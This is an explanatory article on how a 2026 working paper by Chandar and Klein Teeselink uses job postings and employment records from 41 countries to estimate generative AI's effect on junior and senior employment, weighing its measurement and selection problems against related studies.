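# How the Chandar–Klein Teeselink study of 41 countries measures AI's effect on labor demand

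## What did the study set out to measure, and why does it compare firms?

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) is a working paper on how a company's workforce changes after it adopts generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images, such as those behind ChatGPT). Bharat Chandar, a labor economist at Stanford University, and Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, wrote it to find out which workers gain and which lose when a firm adopts the technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released it on 21 September 2026. Chandar and Klein Teeselink used 1.25 billion online job postings and 154 million employment records. Each employment record shows one person's job at one firm and when they held it. The data cover 41 countries and, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg story, run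 from January 2021 to March 2026.

The main finding concerns foreign affiliates, the parts of a multinational company outside its home country. Junior employees came to make up a smaller share of the workforce at foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI than at comparable affiliates of other companies. Most of that change came from growth in senior jobs rather than any loss of junior ones.

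The evidence on total employment is weaker. King's College London titled its news item on the study *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, but in the abstract Chandar and Klein Teeselink claim only "suggestive evidence of modest overall employment growth".

### Labor demand, and why the timing proves little

Labor demand is the amount of work of a given kind that employers want to buy at a given wage. Nobody observes it directly. Employment figures depend both on demand and on how many people are able and willing to do the job. Job postings come closer to showing what employers want, though a firm can advertise a job and never fill it.

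AI can raise or lower labor demand, even where it automates half of a job. In the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of research a year at $10,000 each. AI then halves the time each piece takes, and competition halves the price. If buyers still want ten pieces, the market needs half as much research labor. If the lower price leads them to order, say, twenty-five, it needs a quarter more. Economists call the degree to which demand responds to price the elasticity of demand. Klein Teeselink considers it one of the big open questions in the field, because economists know little about which jobs have high elasticity.

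So a list of the tasks AI can do isn't enough to determine who gains and who loses. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model includes two effects. A firm that becomes more productive may want more workers of every type, while AI also shrinks or enlarges the set of tasks each type does.

Looking at what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't settle much either. Young workers in the United States have done worse since then. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payrolls, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in their sample was about 2% below its November 2022 level by June 2026, while employment had grown in every older age group, in one of them by 11%. But other things changed in the same years. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic hiring boom ended. Remote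 work spread, and some economists think it has hurt young workers' prospects and helped slow entry-level hiring.

A general slowdown would also hurt young people most, even without AI. Since 2022, American firms have hired less, and fewer of their workers have quit or been laid off. This helps people who already have jobs but not 22-year-olds, most of whom still need to be hired.

### Comparing occupations

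Before this paper, both authors had studied the problem by comparing occupations. In this method, researchers judge which of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. In the rough version that Klein Teeselink described to Singh, a task counts if AI can do it in half the time a person now takes. The fraction of tasks that count is the occupation's exposure score. The researchers then track how high-scoring and low-scoring occupations change from before ChatGPT to after it. If higher interest rates slow hiring by the same amount in both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that slowdown. The difference still includes the effect of anything besides AI that hits the high-scoring occupations harder.

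The best-known study of this type is the one Chandar wrote with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen, first in August 2025 and again, with newer data, in August 2026. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore at 89% of its starting level instead of the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace, a shortfall of 19% that the press reported as the "19% gap". There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the gap among young workers came from reduced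 hiring rather than more departures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested whether other factors could explain the result. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and found a shortfall of about 18 percentage points for the youngest workers. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates did not change that figure, and adjusting for remote work lowered it to about 15. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved it to 9, and with all three adjustments together it was 8 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI does best at the knowledge that formal schooling teaches, or it may account for some other problem in the market for graduates.

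They estimate that the pandemic boom explains some of the decline, but less than half. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. That fall reversed the boom and left relative employment in the most exposed occupations about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The decline also continued after interest rates had peaked.

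A harder problem is that the gap is far smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall was about 2 points there and 13 in the ADP records, although the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The three economists seem right to call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

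Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey applied the same approach to hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries, before and after the release of ChatGPT. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, such as data entry and basic administration. The 6.1% is a fall in advertisements, while the 19% refers to young people on American payrolls, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

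Klein Teeselink and Carey argued more broadly that two jobs equally exposed to AI can fare differently, depending on which tasks AI takes over. A human resources specialist who hands the paperwork to AI is left with the delicate cases. Fewer people can do that job, so its pay tends to rise. If AI takes over the difficult part, as it may for junior software engineers, more people can do what remains and pay tends to fall. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports only slightly higher wages for jobs with exposed lower-skill tasks over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

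Postings also fell further in countries with strict employment protection. King's College London says a likely reason is that firms unsure whether AI will soon do a job hesitate to hire someone they may find hard to dismiss.

### What an exposure score leaves out

That explanation points to a weakness in the whole approach, because a firm that hires nobody out of nervousness about AI may not be using any. Klein Teeselink has raised this problem with another of his studies, which scored firms in the United Kingdom by the average AI exposure of their employees' occupations. High-scoring and low-scoring firms followed similar trends until ChatGPT appeared, after which the high-scoring firms hired fewer people and employed fewer juniors. He told Singh that this pattern "could all just reflect uncertainty" about whether firms would need people in a few years, and that he did not think the study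 decisively showed automation.

An exposure score describes what AI could do in a job, but not whether a given employer uses AI. Imagine two accounting firms with the same mix of bookkeepers, auditors and receptionists. One gives every employee an AI assistant and the other bans AI, yet their exposure scores are identical. If both stop hiring trainees, a study based on exposure will show a decline in exposed jobs, but it won't show that the firm without AI stopped hiring too. If only the first firm stops, the study will average the two and understate the effect of adoption.

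In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which firms had adopted AI, because ADP's records carry no firm names to match with outside information. As a partial substitute, they grouped US states by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it had fallen least in the states with the lightest. This is what one would expect if AI use were responsible. But a state is a rough proxy for an employer because it contains many different ones, and states with heavy AI use presumably differ from the rest in many other ways.

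In October 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reviewed what economists knew about AI and work and identified a need for better data on firms' adoption of AI. In their new paper, Chandar and Klein Teeselink try to supply some of that data. They infer whether a company uses generative AI from its job advertisements, then compare adopters with other companies.

### Adopters were different to begin with

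Comparing firms answers the question of who uses AI but raises another, because firms don't adopt AI at random. Economists call this selection into adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI and that the rate was higher among younger and more productive firms. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, found that Danish adopters are larger than non-adopters and employ more people in AI-exposed occupations.

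If adopters have always been twice the size of other firms, a researcher can account for that fixed difference by comparing growth instead of size. But comparing growth is misleading if the two groups were already growing at different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that adopters had been adding senior staff at 4% a year and other firms at 2%. After three years, adopters' senior staff would have grown by about 6 percentage points more, even without AI. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would attribute that whole gap to AI.

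We can't know the direction of the error in advance, because two different kinds of firm are more likely to adopt AI. Productive young firms tend to expand, which would make AI look good for jobs. Firms with many AI-exposed occupations may have been reducing their junior staff since the pandemic boom ended, which would make AI look bad for young workers.

Checking that the two groups grew at the same rate before adoption helps, but it doesn't prove that AI caused any later difference. A company may win a big contract, hire experienced people to run it and buy AI tools for them, all within a few months. The contract would have caused both the hiring and the adoption, but the company's earlier growth would look ordinary, and its payroll would look the same as if AI had caused the hiring.

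Chandar and Klein Teeselink knew of these difficulties well before September. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the comparison of adopting and non-adopting firms a promising direction, but cite the pair's 2026 working paper, *AI and Labor Around the World*, for what can go wrong with it. The problems include selection and poor measurement, since mistaking AI users for non-users blurs the contrast between the groups. Firms may also change their hiring in anticipation of adopting AI, so the "before" period may already reflect some of the effect of adoption. Finally, there are general equilibrium effects, in which one firm's choices affect other firms. If an adopter takes customers and senior staff from a rival, the rival's loss widens the measured gap between them, although the two firms together may employ no more people than before.

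Researchers have dealt with selection in different ways. Bonin and colleagues compared each Danish firm's employment with the path it was already on, then tested whether adopters had deviated more from their paths than non-adopters. Chandar and Klein Teeselink used the foreign affiliates of adopting companies for their comparison and combined it with an instrument, a factor that changes whether a firm adopts AI but affects its employment only through that adoption.

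## What do the job postings and employment records contain, and whom do they miss?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare companies that use generative AI with other companies, using job postings to identify the adopters and employment records to count staff. They have about eight postings for every employment record, but a posting is one advertisement, while a record can cover ten years in the same job.

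Only 22 of the 63 months from January 2021 to March 2026 come before the month of ChatGPT's release, and none come before the pandemic. If the junior share (junior employees as a percentage of all employees) later fell at adopters, we can't tell from these months whether it dropped below its pre-pandemic level or returned to it.

In the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not name their data suppliers, list the 41 countries or explain how they matched companies across the two datasets. Business Standard mentions Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom among the countries where they found a shift away from junior workers.

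### What a job posting measures

Companies that sell job-posting data, such as Lightcast, collect advertisements from job boards and employers' websites. They try to remove duplicates, then use each advertisement's title and text to assign it to an occupation. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on AI and the labor market combines Lightcast's postings with a Census Bureau survey of businesses. The survey can include employers that fill their jobs by word of mouth, which the postings miss.

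The number of postings is a poor guide to how many people a firm hires. A warehouse may hire thirty people from one advertisement. A consultancy may leave one up all year to collect résumés and hire nobody. A hospital that can't find a nurse may advertise the same vacancy every month, and unless the data company spots the repeats, it will count one job as several.

The number of postings for a job can differ greatly from the number of people doing it, as figures on people who develop AI systems show. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses postings to estimate demand for these workers and employee profiles to estimate how many there are. It counted 331,445 postings for such jobs in the United States in 2025, and about 519,000 people doing them in March 2026. If every posting had led to one hire, employers would have hired the equivalent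 of almost two-thirds of that workforce in a year. Many of the postings were probably repeats or never led to a hire, although a fast-growing field could conceivably hire that many people.

### Headcounts change slowly

Employment records get around this problem because they describe people who have the job. By adding up everyone who worked at a firm in a given month, a researcher gets its headcount, which economists call a stock. The start and end dates also give the number of people who arrived and left during the month, which are flows. For junior workers, the two fit together like this:

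juniors at the end of the month = juniors at the start + juniors hired − juniors who left − juniors promoted

Headcount, a stock, responds to a change in hiring much more slowly than flows such as new hires do. Suppose an affiliate has 100 juniors, a fifth of whom leave or are promoted each year, and normally hires 20 replacements. It adopts AI and cuts junior hiring by 30%, to 14 a year. It still has 94 juniors after one year and about 89 after two. If nothing else changes, the number will settle at 70, but only after many years. A researcher who looked only at headcount after the first year would see a 6% decline and could easily miss the 30% cut in hiring.

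Real firms seem to adjust in this way. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of large multinationals that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, found that the firms adjusted first through hiring rather than departures. Bonin and colleagues found the same in Denmark, where the adopters that fell behind their earlier path had hired less rather than laying workers off. For a company that adopted AI in early 2025, Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data cover only about a year of adjustment, so any effect on its junior headcount may have been far from complete when the data ended.

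Promotions can also lower the junior share. If an affiliate promotes five juniors and hires five graduates to replace them, its junior headcount stays the same, its senior headcount rises by five and its junior share falls. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found a similar combination at adopters' affiliates. We can't tell from headcounts alone whether these affiliates recruited experienced people from elsewhere or promoted their own juniors. The difference matters a great deal to those juniors, who may be watching outsiders take the jobs above them instead of moving up. Employment records can distinguish the two if they include job titles, because a promotion then appears as a new title at the same employer. The abstract doesn't separate promotions from outside hires.

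### How researchers build employment records from online profiles

The most accurate employment records come from governments and payroll companies. The Danish register that Bonin and colleagues used contains every wage payment, month by month. But it covers only one country, as do the ADP payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used.

The most likely source of the employment records is online professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, because they name employers and people fill them in much the same way in different countries. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's abstract doesn't make the source clear, and if the records come from somewhere else, the weaknesses of profiles don't apply to their study.

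Revelio Labs, one of the companies that sell data of this kind, compiles its workforce data from public professional profiles, according to *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, an article in the human resources trade publication HCAMag. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Revelio's records to card and bill payments handled by Ramp, a financial technology company, for 21,559 American firms. This showed them which firms were paying for AI and how each firm's headcount changed afterwards.

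The employment records come from profiles in which people list their own jobs, such as "Analyst, Acme Brazil, March 2022 to present". To turn millions of these profiles into data, a company has to separate the jobs in each one, match different spellings of the same employer, and infer each job's occupation and seniority from its title.

A study of multinationals also has to connect each affiliate to its parent company, which is difficult with profiles because people name their employers in different ways. An employee in São Paulo may write the name of the local subsidiary, the parent or a brand that the parent owns. If she writes the parent's name, a researcher needs her location to count her at the Brazilian affiliate. Someone who works at a franchise may name the brand, even though the franchise owner employs them. If the link between an affiliate and its parent is missing, an adopter's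 affiliate may be counted among the control affiliates, which belong to companies not counted as adopters. Such errors tend to shrink the measured effect.

Mergers can bias the estimate in either direction. When a multinational buys a local company with 200 employees, its affiliate may appear to grow by 200 employees even though no new jobs exist. If adopters buy more companies than other multinationals do, some of their apparent growth will come from those purchases. One remedy is to treat the two companies as a single firm throughout the data, including the years before the purchase.

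### Who has a profile

Professional networking sites attract people who expect a profile to help their careers. Accountants and software engineers are more likely to have one than cleaners or machine operators. Older workers who don't plan to change jobs again have little reason to create one, and people in informal work, without a contract or a registered employer, may have no employer to list. Coverage also varies by country because these sites are more popular in some countries than in others.

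In a hotel chain's affiliate, for example, the records might include nearly all the managers and few of the cleaners. That distorts the level of the junior share, but it distorts measures of change less. Suppose an affiliate has 100 juniors and 50 seniors, and 40% of the juniors and 80% of the seniors have profiles. The records contain 40 of each, so the junior share appears to be 50% when it is really 67%. If the affiliate hires five more seniors and four of them have profiles, recorded and actual senior employment both rise by 10%. The recorded junior share falls by 2.4 percentage points, while the true share falls by 2.2. As long as each group's proportion of people with profiles stays constant, the records give correct growth rates but slightly wrong changes in the junior share.

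Leaving out informal workers probably matters little for the main comparison, because multinationals' affiliates mostly employ people formally. It matters more when applying the results to a whole country. In Brazil, for example, informal work is common, so findings about foreign companies' affiliates don't cover a large part of the labor market.

Uneven coverage also makes countries harder to compare. Business Standard quotes Chandar and Klein Teeselink as writing that junior job losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". AI may well have had a bigger effect there, but some of the difference could come from which junior workers the records cover. Where few people have profiles, the juniors in the records are likely to be mostly graduates in office jobs, while in a more digitized country they will include more clerks and shop assistants.

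### People update their profiles late

Many people wait weeks or months before adding a new job to their profile, and graduates in their first job may not create a profile until they start thinking about their second. The most recent months of data therefore miss some new employees. Junior workers are more likely to be missed than senior ones because they are more likely to be new. Late updates about departures have the opposite effect, because people who have left a job still count as employees until they change their profile.

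For example, an affiliate might have 100 juniors and 100 seniors and hire 20 juniors a year. If nobody hired in the last four months has listed the job yet, the records miss roughly seven juniors, and the junior share looks about 1.7 percentage points lower than it is. Business Standard reports that the junior share at adopters fell by 1.9 points. Late updating could therefore produce almost as large a fall in a simple before-and-after comparison at one affiliate, even if the actual share had not changed.

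The comparison with control affiliates removes most of this risk. If new juniors at control affiliates are just as slow to update their profiles, the junior share there will look too low by a similar amount, and subtracting one change from the other will cancel the error. For late updating to explain the result, new juniors at adopters would have to take about four months longer to update than new juniors at similar affiliates elsewhere, which seems unlikely. Staff at companies that use AI may, if anything, update their profiles sooner, in which case the study would understate the fall in the junior share.

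The problem is also smaller for older job starts, because most people who started a job two years before a researcher downloads the data will have listed it by then. Chandar and Klein Teeselink released their paper almost six months after the last month in their data, so some late updates may have had time to arrive. A good test would be to drop the final six or twelve months and see whether the result holds.

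### Which errors the comparison removes

The same reasoning applies to the other errors. For any group of workers, growth in recorded employment is roughly the growth in actual employment plus the growth in coverage, the share of those workers who appear in the records. Comparing two affiliates removes the coverage term if coverage changed at the same rate in both, even if its level differed. If a networking site becomes more popular across Saudi Arabia, recorded employment will rise at both adopters' affiliates and control affiliates there, and subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the increase. Comparing a Saudi affiliate with a British one would not remove it.

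The comparison can't remove an error that begins at companies when they adopt AI. For instance, a company might introduce AI tools and, in the same campaign, encourage its staff to list their new skills on a public profile. Employees without a profile would create one. Those who had worked there since 2019 would list that start date, so they would appear in every month of the data and add no false growth. But people who left in 2022 would never have received the encouragement, and many would still be missing from the earlier months, so the company would seem to have grown faster than it did. If senior staff responded more than juniors, senior employment would seem to have grown faster too, which is the pattern that Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute to AI.

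There is no evidence that this happened, and profile data don't always make juniors look worse off. Using Revelio's records, Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level headcount rose by 12% at the firms that invested most in AI. Still, it would help to compare headcounts from profiles with official ones in a country that has a complete register, such as Denmark. The comparison would need to separate adopters from other firms, because national totals could match even if the errors differed between the two groups.

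### Workers outside the multinationals

The main comparison covers only the foreign affiliates of multinational companies, so even perfect records would leave out many of the people whom AI might affect. It excludes firms that operate in only one country, including most small businesses, which may respond to AI differently. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that the whole employment gap between AI adopters and non-adopters came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees.

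Outcomes for workers may also differ from outcomes at the affiliates. A graduate whom a multinational would once have hired as a junior software engineer may instead join a smaller company or one that adopts AI later, or take a related job such as systems engineering. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* raises these possibilities but does not determine their combined effect across the market. Profiles could help because they follow people from one employer to the next, but they would still miss graduates who can't find a first job and never create a profile.

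## How does the study tell which firms have adopted AI?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink identify companies that use AI by looking for job advertisements that "involve generative AI use", according to the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*. Press coverage tends to leave this out. Business Standard writes about "companies adopting AI", although the researchers could observe only whether a company advertised work involving AI.

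Asking companies in 41 countries the same survey question would be very hard. Official surveys of firms' AI use, such as the Danish one that Bonin and colleagues relied on, usually cover a single country. Job postings already exist for many countries, and each one has a date, so a researcher can see which companies were advertising AI work in 2022.

The abstract doesn't explain how Chandar and Klein Teeselink identified these advertisements, how many a company needed to count as an adopter, or how they dated each company's adoption. It also doesn't report any accuracy checks, the share of companies classified as adopters, or a rule for companies that build AI.

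Three invented job advertisements show why these choices matter. An insurer wants an engineer to connect a language model to its claims system. A marketing agency wants an assistant who can draft posts with ChatGPT. A dentist wants a receptionist who is "comfortable with new tools such as AI". All three arguably involve using generative AI, but the insurer is rebuilding part of its work around AI, while the dentist may not use it at all.

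Some researchers use a broad definition. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of American job postings, counts both ads that ask for generative AI skills and ads that describe work with AI tools. Its author uses labels from Lightcast and treats these mentions as a proxy for firms' internal use of AI, which is difficult to observe.

### A narrower rule: firms that recruit "GenAI integrators"

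The study most like Chandar and Klein Teeselink's uses a much stricter definition of adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025; latest version May 2026), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied 281,111 American firms using almost 200 million job postings and the employment histories in LinkedIn profiles, both from Revelio Labs. They looked for firms recruiting "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work.

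Hosseini and Lichtinger first searched job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT", "large language model" and "prompt engineering". About 603,000 postings, or 0.3%, contained at least one. Some of these could be false matches, because the list includes "Copilot" and an airline's posting for a copilot could match. They therefore used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to sort the matching postings into jobs that involve building or running AI systems (integrator postings), jobs that mainly involve using tools such as ChatGPT, and jobs that involve neither. The model classified 131,845 as integrator postings, about one in every 1,500 of all postings searched.

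One of these came from an IT consultancy that wanted a developer to "integrate AI models into existing systems and applications". The model rejected an advertisement from HireQuotient, which sells recruitment software built on generative AI, because the job was in customer service.

A firm counts as an adopter from the date of its first integrator posting. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had qualified, making up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but about 16% of its employment. Before 2023, roughly 30 firms a month posted their first integrator job. That number reached 456 in August 2023 and 574 in March 2025. The rise is consistent with the postings tracking real adoption, but it would also appear if employers had simply started writing about AI more often.

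Companies that build AI can distort the results of a study like this. If OpenAI hires hundreds of senior engineers to meet demand for its products, that doesn't show how hiring changes at an ordinary employer that starts using them. Hosseini and Lichtinger told the model to exclude developer jobs at AI labs and research on foundation models. They kept consultancies that install AI for other firms because they thought these very likely use it themselves. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink's adopters include many AI builders, some of the growth they found in senior jobs could come from the boom in the AI industry.

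### Firms that the postings misclassify

Researchers who identify AI adopters from job postings will miss firms that use AI but don't mention it in their postings. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this "silent" adoption. For example, a law firm might give every employee an AI assistant in 2024, then advertise for a paralegal the next year with a 2019 posting that asks only for good organizational skills. Silent adoption can also happen without a decision by management, because employees can open a chatbot on their own. More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, according to a survey cited by the Federal Reserve.

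A keyword search can also wrongly count a firm as an adopter. A furniture retailer might advertise for a warehouse supervisor to join "an AI-driven company shaping the future of retail" because its managers think this will impress applicants or investors. The search would count the retailer as an adopter even if nobody in the warehouse uses AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts more trust in job titles. An employer that puts AI in a title has probably made it central to the role, while a mention elsewhere may have little to do with the job. In the United States, the number of distinct job titles that refer to AI rose from 159 in 2023 to 822 in early 2026, about one title in twelve. A researcher who relied on titles alone would not count the furniture retailer, but would also miss the marketing agency whose assistant drafts posts with ChatGPT.

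To check that their adopters were doing more with AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 18.3 million job descriptions that people had written on their own profiles. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share mentioning AI-related terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. This is good evidence that the postings reflected real work with AI, but weaker evidence that AI had spread through the firm, because a company that advertises for an integrator and hires one gains an employee whose profile mentions AI, even if nobody else there uses it.

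Adoption dates can be wrong too. Suppose a bank gives its analysts AI tools in spring 2023, cuts its graduate intake that summer and first advertises for an AI specialist in autumn 2024. A researcher would date its adoption to autumn 2024 and count the smaller graduate intake as part of the period before adoption, so the measured effect would be too small. The bank's hiring would also seem to have diverged from that of other firms before it adopted AI, which researchers usually take as a warning that adopters and other firms weren't comparable. Other firms advertise before they adopt AI, because they need to hire someone to start using it. Any effect on them would appear some time after the supposed adoption date.

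### Hidden adopters shrink the measured gap

The more AI users there are among the supposed non-adopters, the more the measured gap shrinks. For example, if adopting AI lowers a firm's junior share by 2.5 percentage points and a quarter of the supposed non-adopters use AI, the junior share in that group also falls, by an average of about 0.6 points. The measured gap is then about 1.9 points instead of 2.5.

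Supposed adopters that don't use AI, such as the furniture retailer, shrink the gap in the same way. With both kinds of error, the result is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of supposed non-adopters that use AI − share of supposed adopters that don't)

The measured gap in this example equals the 1.9-point fall that Business Standard reports only because of the numbers chosen, so the match isn't evidence that the true figure is 2.5. The formula applies only to a simple comparison of the two groups. With an instrumental variable, the same errors can make an estimate too large.

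Many adopters may be hidden. In the executive survey *Firm Data on AI*, 69% of firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used AI, almost twenty times the 3.7% that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. The abstract of Chandar and Klein Teeselink's paper gives no comparable figure.

The two percentages measure different things. The executives' answers came later and covered all AI, including older machine learning for processing data. The difference in dates can't explain much of the gap, though. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Smith (2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. Even that 40% is more than ten times the share of firms that had advertised for an integrator by March 2025. *Firm Data on AI* notes that recent studies' estimates of adoption differ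 by more than a factor of ten.

The dilution is probably much smaller than these surveys suggest at face value, because many firms that use AI use it very little. If two-thirds of supposed non-adopters used AI and responded to it just as adopters did, a measured gap of 1.9 points would mean a true gap of 5.7, which is probably far too high. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 90% reported that it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. A firm counts among the 69% even if its finance director only sometimes asks a chatbot to shorten an email, and such a firm is unlikely to have changed its hiring.

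The dilution depends on how many firms have changed their staffing because of AI without mentioning it in a job advertisement, which neither survey measures. A study based on postings is best read as comparing firms committed enough to AI to advertise for it with a mixture of light users, adopters that don't mention it in their postings, and firms that don't use it.

### What happened at firms that recruited integrators

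Hosseini and Lichtinger found a larger effect on junior workers than Chandar and Klein Teeselink did. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years, and this didn't visibly change after ChatGPT's release.

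A firm in trouble might cut its junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects both groups equally. They again found a relative fall of about 9%. Among juniors at adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed ones. Seniors showed no such fall.

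Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if their hiring had changed as it did at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80%, but they divide by an average of five junior hires that seems to cover all the firms in the sample, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Their descriptive figures suggest that adopters hired about 15 juniors per quarter, which would make the reduction closer to 25%. Fewer juniors also left, which offset some of the lost hiring, and promotions rose only slightly.

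Junior employment at these firms started to fall in early 2023, when most of them had not yet advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT led firms to stop hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. But they also tracked junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first integrator posting. In that comparison, junior employment did not differ significantly in the two years before the posting, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. If many firms had cut junior hiring before they advertised, some of the decline should have appeared before the posting. It's hard to see how both comparisons can be right about when the decline began.

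Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their measure misses silent adopters, which they argue makes their estimates too small. They also test a wider definition that adds any firm where at least one employee's profile describes building AI into the firm's work. This raises the number of adopters from 10,433 to 38,441, or 13.6% of firms, yet the fall in junior relative to senior employment stays about the same. If the 28,000 added firms were ordinary non-users, the estimate should have shrunk to roughly a quarter of its size, so these firms seem to have lost junior staff too. That supports the original result, although the added firms may resemble the first group in ways unrelated to AI. The wider definition surely still misses many silent adopters, because only about 42% of the jobs listed on profiles come with a description.

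Chandar and Klein Teeselink also offer the wider definition as an answer to the problem of "ghost" postings, which advertise AI jobs but never lead to AI work. This answer is less convincing because the wider group still includes every firm that qualified through a posting alone. The increase in AI terms on employees' profiles is a better answer.

Another concern is that recruiting an integrator may be correlated with something else that hurts juniors. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that it is premature to blame AI for the decline in early-career hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home. Using data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, they looked separately at exposure to AI and to remote work. A large increase in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by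 2025.

Lambert and Schindler's argument may apply to firms that place integrator postings, although they did not study those postings. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, 47% of juniors at adopting firms worked in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22% at other firms. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm wouldn't solve this problem if remote work makes new graduates harder to train but has little effect on experienced staff.

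The sample also leaves out about 800 of the largest employers, which probably include many multinationals like those Chandar and Klein Teeselink study. Hosseini and Lichtinger added them back as a check and found a similar fall in junior employment, but they had not analyzed these firms' postings and assumed that all of them were adopters.

### Only firms that are hiring place advertisements

Companies that recruit more have more chances to mention AI in a job posting, and a company that isn't recruiting has none, however much AI it uses. The measure of adoption is therefore linked to employment growth even if AI has no effect on employment.

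If advertisements for senior jobs mention AI more often than those for junior jobs, companies hiring senior staff are more likely to be classified as adopters. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of advertisements for senior jobs mention AI and 1% of those for junior jobs do. Two companies use AI to the same extent and place 40 advertisements each, one only for senior jobs and the other only for junior jobs. The chance that at least one advertisement mentions AI is 87% for the first company and 33% for the second. If a single mention is enough to classify a company as an adopter, the adopters will include a disproportionate number of companies that were expanding their senior staff anyway. The junior share of their staff will fall relative to other companies', and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of AI.

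Hosseini and Lichtinger's data fit this pattern. Their adopters had an average of 546 employees and hired about 30 people per quarter, while other firms had 108 employees and hired six. Juniors made up 41% of the workforce at adopters and 55% elsewhere. More tellingly, senior employment at adopters, relative to other firms, grew by about 10% in the two years before the first integrator posting, the supposed adoption date, and then stayed roughly level. This would happen if firms tended to post their first AI job after expanding their senior staff.

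The link between hiring and advertising is a bigger problem for Chandar and Klein Teeselink than for Hosseini and Lichtinger. In the 41-country study, the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew, which is what that link would produce. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's American study, the number of juniors fell. A burst of senior hiring can't easily explain that, especially since junior employment had shown no unusual trend before the first posting.

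Researchers can weaken this link by using the percentage of a company's job advertisements that involve AI, rather than whether it has ever posted one. They can also compare companies that placed similar numbers of advertisements for similar jobs. For a multinational, they can judge adoption only by postings in its home country and then measure employment at its foreign affiliates, so that the Brazilian affiliate's own recruitment couldn't make the company count as an adopter. The abstract doesn't specify whether Chandar and Klein Teeselink counted advertisements placed by affiliates. Even if they didn't, a company that is expanding worldwide may recruit senior staff at home and in Brazil at the same time.

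## How are workers sorted into junior and senior?

Whether AI changes the junior share depends on who counts as junior. Chandar and Klein Teeselink don't define "junior" or "senior" in the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*. They also don't state there what determines a worker's level, how many levels they use, where they separate junior from senior, or whether moving that cutoff changes the result.

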